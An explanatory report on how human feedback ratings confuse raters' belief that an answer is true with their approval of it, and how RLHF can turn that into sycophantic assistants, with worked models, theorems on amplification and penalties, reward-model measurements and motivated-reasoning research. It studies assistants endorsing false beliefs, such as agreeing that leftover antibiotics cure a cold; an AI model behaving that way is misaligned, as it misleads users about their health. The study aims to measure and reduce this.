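# Separating Belief in Truth from Approval in Human Feedback Data

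## How ratings train a model, and what a rating can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants using people's judgments of the assistants' answers. Companies use it to turn a language model, which generates text by predicting one word after another, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. In outline, people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their picks. The assistant is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as clarity or tact.

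The training data show which answer a rater chose, but not why. The rater may think the answer is true, may just like it, or may have a mix of both in mind. An assistant that learns from this mix may learn to flatter. How often raters confuse truth with liking is an empirical question, and so is whether asking about each separately would produce assistants that flatter less. Both depend on what happens to a rating after someone gives it.

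### From preference pairs to a trained assistant

Suppose a user with a heavy cold tells the assistant that they are about to finish some antibiotics left over from last winter, believing the tablets will clear up the cold faster. This belief is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The assistant produces two answers. One calls the plan sensible and suggests taking the tablets with food. The other explains that the tablets will do nothing for a cold and can have side effects, and suggests rest, fluids and a doctor if the fever lasts. A rater reads both answers and picks one. The two answers, with a label recording the rater's choice, make up a preference pair. This is a mixed pair, meaning that one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it.

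Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. A company first fine-tunes the language model on example conversations until it follows instructions. It then collects preference pairs and uses them to train a reward model (some papers call it a preference model), which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, it trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI set this pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking was split into pairs, from six pairs for four answers to thirty-six for nine.

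A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward, in place of the next word. The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects rewards to human choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

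If the agreeing answer has a reward of 2.1 and the correcting answer has a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1.1. Since e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer is 1/1.33, or about 75 percent. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 2.1 by itself therefore doesn't mean that an answer is fairly good, let alone probably true.

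Training uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. For each pair, it computes −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and it adjusts the model to lower the average. With the rewards above, −log P is 0.29 for a label favoring the agreeing answer and 1.39 for one favoring the correcting answer, so the less expected label changes the rewards more. If three raters in four pick the agreeing answer, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is about 1.1, whether those raters were misinformed, charmed or in a hurry.

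*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complex process, and the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons. Using the formula therefore doesn't require believing that human values literally sit on one scale. Some information is lost even before that approximation. Anthropic's early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), learned from crowdworkers who could mark how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, recording only which of the two answers was preferred.

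In the last step, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training also subtracted a penalty that grew as the assistant drifted from its starting point, to stop it from learning to exploit the reward model's errors. Best-of-N is a simpler alternative that samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the assistant unchanged. Optimization can amplify a tendency in the ratings. For example, given only the two answers about the cold, best-of-two returns the agreeing one every time, although raters would pick it only three times in four.

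Lambert describes RLHF as now used alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Lambert also notes that AI models now supply many preference labels, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company combines, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Training can therefore already reward truth and liking separately, but someone still has to set their relative weights, and a correctness signal is much easier to build for arithmetic than for advice about a cold. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, so the ambiguity in those pairs remains.

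### Credence, approval and sycophancy

Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true, from 0 to 1. A rater who is almost sure that antibiotics do nothing for a cold might have a credence of 0.05 in the user's belief that they help. Approval is how much a rater likes an answer or wants more like it, for whatever reason. That reason may well be that the answer is true, so credence and approval are often high or low together, and when they are, using a single rating does little harm. But credence applies to one claim, while approval applies to a whole answer, which can contain several. An answer whose main point is false might still include sound advice to take the tablets with food, so even "is this answer true?" is a slightly unclear question.

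Rating instructions have tended to mix raters' belief that a response is true with their approval of it. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to make a single choice of the more helpful and honest response, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. For its final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI defined "helpful" and "truthful" separately and told labelers to put truthfulness first for most tasks, but it had them put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. For borderline cases in the evaluations, it told labelers to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is almost entirely a question of approval.

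Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. If it means informative, raters should prefer the correcting answer about antibiotics. If it means emotionally supportive, there is a reasonable case for the agreeing answer. There is at least some case for that answer if "helpful" means actionable, since it includes directions for taking the tablets. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer in a pair need not be correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative.

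Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or good judgment call for correction. In ordinary English the word implies a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to calculated insincerity for personal gain, and argues that this older sense assumes a human agent. Work on AI mostly drops the motive and looks at behavior. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, particularly by matching a user's beliefs rather than answering truthfully. That paper took the idea from earlier writing on AI risk. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, which described sycophants as people who want to make you happy in the short term regardless of the consequences.

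Some definitions of sycophancy are narrower. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, and both from genuine agreement with a user who is right. It also examines only cases where the model gives the correct answer to a neutrally worded question. By that standard, a model that gets the facts about antibiotics wrong no matter who asks is ignorant rather than sycophantic. The agreeing answer in the example endorses the plan, which is agreement, and calls it sensible, which is praise.

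### Five ways the agreeing answer can win

Suppose the rater chooses the agreeing answer. At least five states of mind could have led to that choice. The numbers below are invented, and the credences are in the claim that antibiotics clear up a cold faster.

| Why the agreeing answer wins | Credence before reading | Credence after reading | Answer the rater likes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater shares the misconception | 0.90 | 0.90 | Agreeing |
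| The answer persuades the rater | 0.40 | 0.80 | Agreeing |
| The rater knows it is false but likes it | 0.05 | 0.05 | Agreeing |
| The rater comes to believe it because it is welcome | 0.40 | 0.80 | Agreeing |
| The rater guesses what the user would enjoy | 0.05 | 0.05 | Correcting |

A rater who believes in antibiotics for colds will honestly favor the answer that agrees with that belief, a pattern known as self-agreement. Adding a separate question about truth doesn't help here, because the rater will sincerely answer "true". Raters with medical training would help, as would a reliable reference shown next to the two answers. Hiring more raters of the same kind is a weaker fix. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that Condorcet's reasoning about majorities can justify a yes-or-no label on factual matters, but that reasoning requires each voter to be more likely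 right than wrong. Where a misconception is common, a larger majority makes the wrong label look more reliable.

Persuasion is different because the rater started out undecided. A fluent agreeing answer, perhaps with a plausible story about stopping an infection early, raised their credence from 0.40 to 0.80, so asking for it afterward is too late. The remedy has to either record their credence before they read anything or give them something to weigh against the answer, such as time to look things up or a rebuttal from another source. Persuasion is probably the most worrying of the five over a long training run, because the labels then reward persuasiveness, and an assistant can become more persuasive without getting any better at medicine.

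A rater may also know that the tablets won't work and still pick the agreeing answer, because it is friendly and the correcting one reads like a lecture. This rater approves of an answer they don't believe, so the obvious remedy is to ask about belief and approval separately. The rater can then mark the claim false and the tone pleasant, and the designers can decide how to use each rating. This works only if liking an answer doesn't affect the truth score. The designers could instead keep the same form and show raters a correcting answer that is just as warm, so that warmth is no longer a reason to choose the false one.

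The rater who comes to believe the claim because it is welcome has the same two credences in the table as the rater whom the answer persuaded. Asking for the rater's credence before and after they read the answer would show that it changed, but not why. Suppose this rater has a cold too, and a half-finished packet in the drawer. They would like the agreeing answer to be right, so they scrutinize it less. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence. The rater would answer a separate truth question sincerely, but the wish would already have influenced their credence. Comparing raters who have a stake in the claim with raters who have none could reveal the effect. Possible remedies are to use raters who don't care how the question comes out, or to give raters a reason to care about accuracy, such as payment for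 it.

One way to remove the stake is to have someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated answers to their own prompts, an arrangement known as author-coupled labeling. Lambert lists it among the open questions in data collection, crediting John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as the inspiration, and gives avoiding sycophancy as the reason to separate writing prompts from rating answers. This separation is difficult in a long conversation, because somebody has to choose a reply before the next message can follow, and a stranger can't easily do that in real time.

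Raters who did not write the prompt may also guess at what the user wanted. InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, and OpenAI asked them to do their best to infer what the user intended. A conscientious labeler might favor a yes because the user plainly wants one, while thinking the correcting answer better. Neither medical training nor payment for accurate credences would change that label. The labeler's beliefs are fine, and it is the instructions that need changing. Coyne contrasts questions about other people's views, such as whether most people would find an output offensive, with questions that call on what the rater knows: "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Labelers could also be told that the user's interests count for more than the user's pleasure.

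Real raters will mix these, and some labels may not reflect any view. Ghafouri and colleagues use the survey research term "non-attitude" for a response that someone gives only because the task demands one, and they recommend excluding or downweighting such labels. This is a sixth treatment, for labels that carry no information about truth or liking.

### Where approval is the right thing to measure

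Many prompts have no true answer. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different assistants, and asks how anyone would decide which is better. A rater can have a credence in an answer about who is president of the United States, but the poems offer no such claim to assess, and what readers like is a large part of what the assistant ought to learn. The same applies to comfort, since one person panicking about a presentation may want brisk reassurance and another may want some sympathy first, and the person asking is the best judge of which one helped.

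Values are harder, because it matters whose approval counts. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, they may supply evidence about facts or about a community's opinions, or they may have some authority of their own to settle how a system behaves, as a representative sample of the public might. The role determines whom to hire and how to interpret disagreement. Medical knowledge qualifies someone to say whether antibiotics work on colds, and if two such raters disagree, at least one is wrong. But a representative panel could split evenly on how an assistant should weigh frankness against kindness without anyone being wrong. Coyne mainly recommends breaking rating into separable dimensions and choosing raters, instructions and checks for each.

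The user with the cold needs at least two of these. Whether the tablets will help is a matter of fact, but how gently to deliver the news is partly up to the user. Other prompts are harder to divide. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job is asking partly about what they value and partly about their odds of finding another job. A rater who prefers the encouraging answer could be responding to either.

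## What theory says one rating can and cannot reveal

A toy model, invented here for illustration, shows how little one choice reveals about the person who made it. Take the mixed pair about antibiotics and suppose that only two things move a rater. The credence gap is how much likelier the rater thinks the agreeing answer's claim is than the correcting answer's. For someone with credence c in the user's belief, it is c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. The liking gap is how much more the rater likes the agreeing answer for reasons other than its truth, on a scale from −1 to 1. A weighted sum of the two gives the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it:

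log-odds = a × (credence gap) + b × (liking gap)

In this example, a is 1 and b is 2. Ruth thinks the tablets work. Her credence is 0.90, so her credence gap is 0.8, and she likes the agreeing answer slightly more than the other (0.15). Her log-odds of picking it are 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.1. Colin is nearly sure the tablets do nothing. His credence is 0.05, so his credence gap is −0.9, but he likes the agreeing answer much more than the other (1.0). His log-odds are 1 × (−0.9) + 2 × 1.0 = 1.1. Both therefore pick the agreeing answer 75 percent of the time. Asking them a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of that rate but wouldn't distinguish Ruth from Colin.

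The choices don't reveal the weights either. Ruth would choose exactly as she does if she ignored liking and gave credence a weight of 1.375. But if the designers knew both raters' credences and likings, and could assume that the two raters share the same weights, they would have two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution would be a = 1 and b = 2. This is the argument for asking raters about belief separately, and it depends on their answers being accurate.

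### When liking leaks into the truth question

Suppose the form now asks raters how likely the user's claim is to be true, and liking colors the reply:

reported credence = held credence + h × (liking gap)

If h is zero, raters report what they believe. If h is 0.2, Colin reports 0.25 instead of 0.05. If designers build the reward from reported credence alone, still with weight a, the reward gap is a × (2c − 1) plus 2ah times the liking gap. In the original choice, liking contributed b times the liking gap, so a share 2ah/b of its influence remains. With the weights above, that share equals h, so a fifth of the tilt from liking remains when h is 0.2.

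A fifth isn't enough to change Colin's verdict, because his report favors the correcting answer until h reaches 0.45, where his reported credence crosses one half. A rater with the same liking but a held credence of 0.40 crosses over at h = 0.1. Leakage therefore changes verdicts most easily when raters are unsure, and those may well be the questions on which a user most needs a frank answer.

Giving the truth question more weight doesn't help, because it scales up the leaked liking along with the belief. Subtracting h times the liking gap would remove the leak if h were known, but one report doesn't reveal h, because a report of 0.25 could come from Colin or from someone who holds a credence of 0.25 and leaks nothing. To find h, the designers have to intervene, for instance by rewriting the agreeing answer in a colder tone without changing its claim. If the liking gap then falls from 1 to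 0 and the average report falls from 0.25 to 0.05, h is 0.2. But a reader might reasonably take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, in which case changing the tone changes the belief and not just the report. Researchers test rating forms for this kind of leakage, which they call the halo effect. The correction doesn't remove the effect of motivated reasoning, which changes the credence itself and not h.

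### Too many explanations fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, has a much more general version of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, sometimes mistakenly. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the behavior whatever the person wants. Colin might love agreement and pursue it competently, love truth and be bad at choosing it, or even hate the agreeing answer and have a planner that reliably picks what he likes least.

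Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. "This person wants exactly what they do" is among the shortest descriptions available. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposites. They also argue, without a proof, that any sensible account of a person is longer, because it has to record how strongly each bias acts in each situation. They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that we can't get from observation alone.

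A credence report is also behavior, so the theorem still applies when raters are asked a separate question about truth. The question helps only if we also assume something about how people answer it, such as that h is zero, or small and roughly constant. This assumption is much more modest than the one a single rating needs, and experiments can challenge it. Researchers can still ask about truth, but the theorem gives them reason to state the assumption openly.

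Later work shows that stronger assumptions about a person's errors let an observer learn more about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If an observer knows only that the person's average shortfall shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn the person's favorite action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. If the person's errors follow a fixed rule that makes better options more likely to be chosen, the observer can recover the whole reward function to within a bounded error. The Bradley–Terry formula is such a rule, but it identifies reward differences only for the comparisons that the data cover, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

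Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs by making stronger assumptions. For example, two people may both want a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The one who believes the grid wraps around will prefer a path off the left edge, while the one who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer a different path. The model scores each path by the reward so far plus the person's estimate of the reward to come. It recovers the shared goal even when that estimate is wrong, because it specifies in advance how beliefs affect the choice. Nobody has an equally precise account of how beliefs affect a judgment about two paragraphs of medical advice.

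Raters also hold beliefs about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so the right label depends on how well the car will drive after training. They tested whether such beliefs affect ratings by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favored caution more (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis kept only answers participants gave with extreme confidence.

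Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a labeler misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times the error. The proof assumes noiseless labels and an agent simple enough to store its choices in a table. For a chat assistant, the comparable case would be a rater who rejects accurate dosing advice because they doubt that the assistant can handle the follow-up question. A form with questions only about truth and liking would not record that reason.

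### From tilted labels to a flattering assistant

Choosing a remedy requires knowing why raters prefer agreement, but predicting the effect of training doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a bias from the labels through the reward model to the assistant's behavior. They start with a base model, which is the assistant before preference training, and a prompt that signals a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let r be an answer's reward, and let β, the optimization strength, set how lightly training penalizes drift from the base model. In the ideal case, the trained assistant gives each answer with its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This leads to their first theorem:

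change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones.

Suppose agreement wins 60 percent of mixed pairs, which is a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. For simplicity, assume all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have a reward 0.405 lower. The base model agrees 30 percent of the time. At strength 1, an agreeing answer has a relative weight of 1.5 and a correcting answer a weight of 1. Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15 and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, so the trained assistant's agreement rises by 0.105/1.15, or about 9 points, to 39 percent. At strength 4, with the same mild preference among raters, the relative weight is 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, and agreement reaches 68 percent.

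The effect of training also depends on how often the base model endorses the false belief. A model that endorses it only 1 percent of the time would reach just 5 percent at strength 4, because training has so few agreeing answers to promote. Best-of-N also increases agreement, but it selects using only the ranking of rewards. With four samples, the model that starts at 30 percent produces at least one agreeing answer 76 percent of the time, and best-of-four returns an agreeing answer in those cases whether the reward gap is 0.405 or 0.001.

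The same arithmetic shows the effect a leaky truth question would have after training. Suppose every rater is like Colin, the base model agrees 30 percent of the time, and rewards are again constant within each group.

| Source of the reward | Reward gap favoring agreement | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin's choices | 1.1 | 56% | 97% |
| Reported credence, h = 0.5 | 0.1 | 32% | 39% |
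| Reported credence, h = 0.2 | −0.5 | 21% | 5% |
| Reported credence, h = 0 | −0.9 | 15% | 1% |

A moderate leak slows the improvement without reversing it. On this model, designers only need a truth question clean enough that informed raters answer correctly more than half the time.

### Why counting wins is not enough

Real answers vary in quality within each group, so Shapira and colleagues measure bias across many pairs. Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, can raise or lower the agreeing group's reward relative to the correcting group's. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, with each pair weighted by how often the base model would produce its two answers. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, this statistic equals the agreeing group's average reward minus the correcting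 group's. When optimization is weak, agreement rises if the statistic is positive and falls if it is negative.

Averaging log-odds and counting wins can give opposite results. Suppose agreement wins 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs and 1 percent of the time in the rest, or 54 percent overall. The log-odds are 0.405 for a 60 percent chance and −4.6 for a 1 percent chance. The average is therefore 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, which tilts against agreement even though agreement usually wins.

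How long the reversal lasts depends on which answers cause the lopsided losses. If a tenth of the agreeing answers are terrible, training soon eliminates them and promotes the other agreeing answers. Agreement then falls only at strengths below about 0.1, and at strength 1 it rises from 30 to 37 percent. If a tenth of the correcting answers are outstanding, training promotes those, and agreement falls at every strength, to about 4 percent at strength 1. The two cases have the same win rates and bias statistic. This is a reason to include some outstanding corrections in a dataset, since a few can outweigh many mediocre ones.

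The statistic can also mislead when raters' choices don't fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers with inconsistent preferences in which the statistic is 0.32, yet the fitted rewards favor correction by 0.07. They prove that a statistic above ε/(δ(1 − δ)) still guarantees a positive reward gap, where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the win probabilities, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. With probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, a statistic of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. That is a demanding condition, though the gap may be positive even when it isn't met.

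### The smallest penalty that stops the drift

If the reward favors agreement, designers can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues look for the assistant that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained one while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training finds it if the reward for an agreeing answer to a false-belief prompt is lower by

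λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the 60 percent example, λ is 0.405 at any strength, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30 percent.

The penalty has a modest goal, since an assistant that endorsed false beliefs 30 percent of the time before training still does so afterward. It also requires a detector that can recognize agreement, including agreement conveyed by omission, and the assistant may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes. Knowing which of the user's beliefs are false is harder, but without that knowledge the penalty would also punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. The result is purely theoretical, though researchers have tested penalties and related constraints in training experiments,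 including one in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026).

### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement in practice. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, as in a question about whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

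Corrections received the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40 percent. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's answer. An average over all prompts could hide the minority on which training makes things worse.

They next applied best-of-N to answers from a separate model. Sampling more answers made the selected one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the remaining prompts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. The best-of-N result supports the mechanism, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers.

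A bigger problem with the 30 to 40 percent figure is that the comparison didn't control for length or sentiment. The instructions that produced agreement probably also produced a more encouraging style, so some of the tilt may be a preference for warmth, the same confusion that affects human ratings. The study also didn't measure the mixed-pair statistic in human choices. Its measurements begin with the reward, so only the proofs support the step from biased raters to a biased reward.

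### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might favor agreement with a false belief. One is liking without belief, as in Colin's case, and the other is self-agreement, as in Ruth's. If self-agreement matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who writes a misconception into a prompt usually believes it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this author-coupled labeling produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than labeling by other people, but they neither prove nor test the conjecture.

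Independent labeling would help least with the most popular misconceptions, as a hypothetical example suggests. Suppose people who hold a misconception pick the answer that agrees with it 75 percent of the time, and everyone else picks it 30 percent of the time. If all the authors hold the misconception, author-coupled labels favor agreement 75 percent of the time. Independent labelers from a population in which 40 percent hold it would favor agreement 48 percent of the time, which removes the tilt. If 80 percent of the population hold it, they would still favor agreement 66 percent of the time.

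*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the lean toward agreeable answers differs across three preference datasets whose raters had different roles. This suggests that authorship may matter, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

A proper test would hold the prompts and answer pairs fixed and vary only who rates them. Researchers could collect prompts containing false beliefs and record how confident each writer is in the belief before any answer appears. The writers, strangers who share the belief, and strangers who don't would then rate the same mixed pairs. If writers and believing strangers favored agreement equally, and more than the unbelieving strangers did, self-agreement would be the likely cause. If writers favored it more than equally confident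 believing strangers, having written the prompt would matter too, perhaps because people are reluctant to be corrected. Similar rates in all three groups would count against the conjecture. Training one reward model on the writers' labels and another on the strangers' would then show whether the difference carries over to the rewards.

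## Psychology experiments on belief, desire and loyalty

A rater may sincerely call a false answer true because they already believed it or because they want it to be true. Psychologists have spent decades trying to separate these influences, mostly in experiments about politics, where strong beliefs and strong wishes tend to go together.

### How a wish could change a belief

Most of this research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right conclusion, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular one. On Kunda's account, accuracy goals lead people to reason in the way they consider most appropriate, while directional goals lead them to use the memories and standards of evidence most likely to yield the answer they want. A person who hopes that leftover antibiotics will clear up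 a cold might remember taking some one winter and feeling better in three days, but forget the colds that went away just as fast without them.

Kunda also thought that people can believe what they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Wishes should therefore influence beliefs more on unsettled questions, such as whether a supplement improves sleep, than on questions with a clear answer. Few people could persuade themselves that antibiotics mend a broken leg, even if they badly wanted to avoid the hospital.

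Researchers disagree about which wishes are strong enough to bias judgment. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. In Kunda's account, the wish to keep enjoying coffee can by itself bias how this person judges the news. Others argue that the wish matters only because being a coffee drinker is part of how the person sees themselves. Hutmacher and colleagues lean toward treating relevance to identity as the key variable, but they note that similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity.

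### The classic experiments and their replications

In the best-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with different laws. The researchers swapped which method went with which result, so that students' preference for one conclusion couldn't be due to its method. Both groups rated the study that confirmed their own view as more convincing and reported that their views had become more extreme.

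Later studies support the biased ratings much more than the polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and again found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues. On capital punishment, their participants also reported becoming more extreme, but attitudes measured before and after reading did not show it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes genuine polarization as "real but infrequent", and distinguishes it from a neutral person forming a moderate opinion. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no evidence that opposing information hardened people's views. On rating forms, asking raters whether an answer changed their mind may not give the same result as comparing their credences before and after.

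Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people judge arguments about affirmative action and gun control. In two experiments, they told a total of about 260 students to put their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They accepted those arguments uncritically and put their effort into rebutting the others. Taber and Lodge also reported polarization, especially among students with the strongest opinions and the most political knowledge. Asking raters to be objective may therefore do little, and being generally well informed may not protect them from bias either, perhaps because it gives them more rebuttals. A doctor rating a claim about antibiotics has a different sort of expertise, because knowing what antibiotics do bears directly on the claim.

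*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) provides the most useful estimate of the overall size of the bias. It pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants in total, that tested whether people evaluate otherwise identical information more favorably when it supports their political side. The average correlation was 0.245, and was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). With groups of equal size and bell-shaped ratings, that is a gap of about half a standard deviation. Someone who saw the welcome version would then rate it higher than someone who saw the unwelcome version about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without bias. We can't tell from this estimate how much of the gap comes from desire.

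### The same pattern without any wish

Ruth and Colin, the raters from the earlier example, can show why. Suppose each reads a study reporting that antibiotics shorten colds. Ruth's credence that they do is 0.90 beforehand, and Colin's is 0.05. Neither cares how the question comes out, and both think the study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right result, while an unsound one gives either result with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of evidence, a reader with prior credence c should believe the study is sound with probability

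P(sound, given the result) = c / (c + 0.5)

This comes to 64 percent for Ruth and 9 percent for Colin. If the same study had reported that antibiotics don't help, it would be 17 percent for Ruth and 66 percent for Colin. An experimenter who switched the result and compared the ratings would find a large "bias" in both of them, although they have no wishes and make no mistakes in reasoning. People sensibly use a report's conclusion to judge its reliability all the time, as when they take a report that a perpetual motion machine works as good evidence of a measurement error.

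Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem undermines both of the field's standard designs. In outcome switching, researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In party-cue experiments, they attribute identical information to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. These designs isolate desire only if the switch affects people's judgments solely through what they want. But changing the conclusion also changes how plausible it is to the reader, and changing the source changes how much reason the reader has to trust it.

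In the example, both readers move toward the study's conclusion, Ruth to 0.96 and Colin to 0.14, so this simple model explains their unequal ratings but not polarization. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence. If people have different background knowledge about what a piece of evidence means, their beliefs may properly move further apart after they see the same mixed evidence.

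Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised the prior-belief objection against the meta-analysis's 51 experiments. Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that they had chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople would call the results bias. The first point is somewhat persuasive, but the second doesn't help much, since people can agree to call a pattern bias without knowing its cause.

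This objection is limited because desire may have shaped the prior belief itself. Ruth's prior of 0.90 might come from years of noticing the recoveries she hoped for, in which case her response to today's study is rational but her prior isn't. Neither a half-hour experiment nor a truth question on a rating form can detect this.

### Designs that control for prior belief

Some experiments are designed so that a rational person's prior beliefs can't produce the result. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one by Michael Thaler. Participants first estimate a quantity, such as a crime rate, choosing a number they consider equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may or may not be reliable then tells them the true number is higher or lower than their estimate. Because they thought both equally likely, the message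 gives them no reason to trust or distrust the source. Thaler's participants still tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

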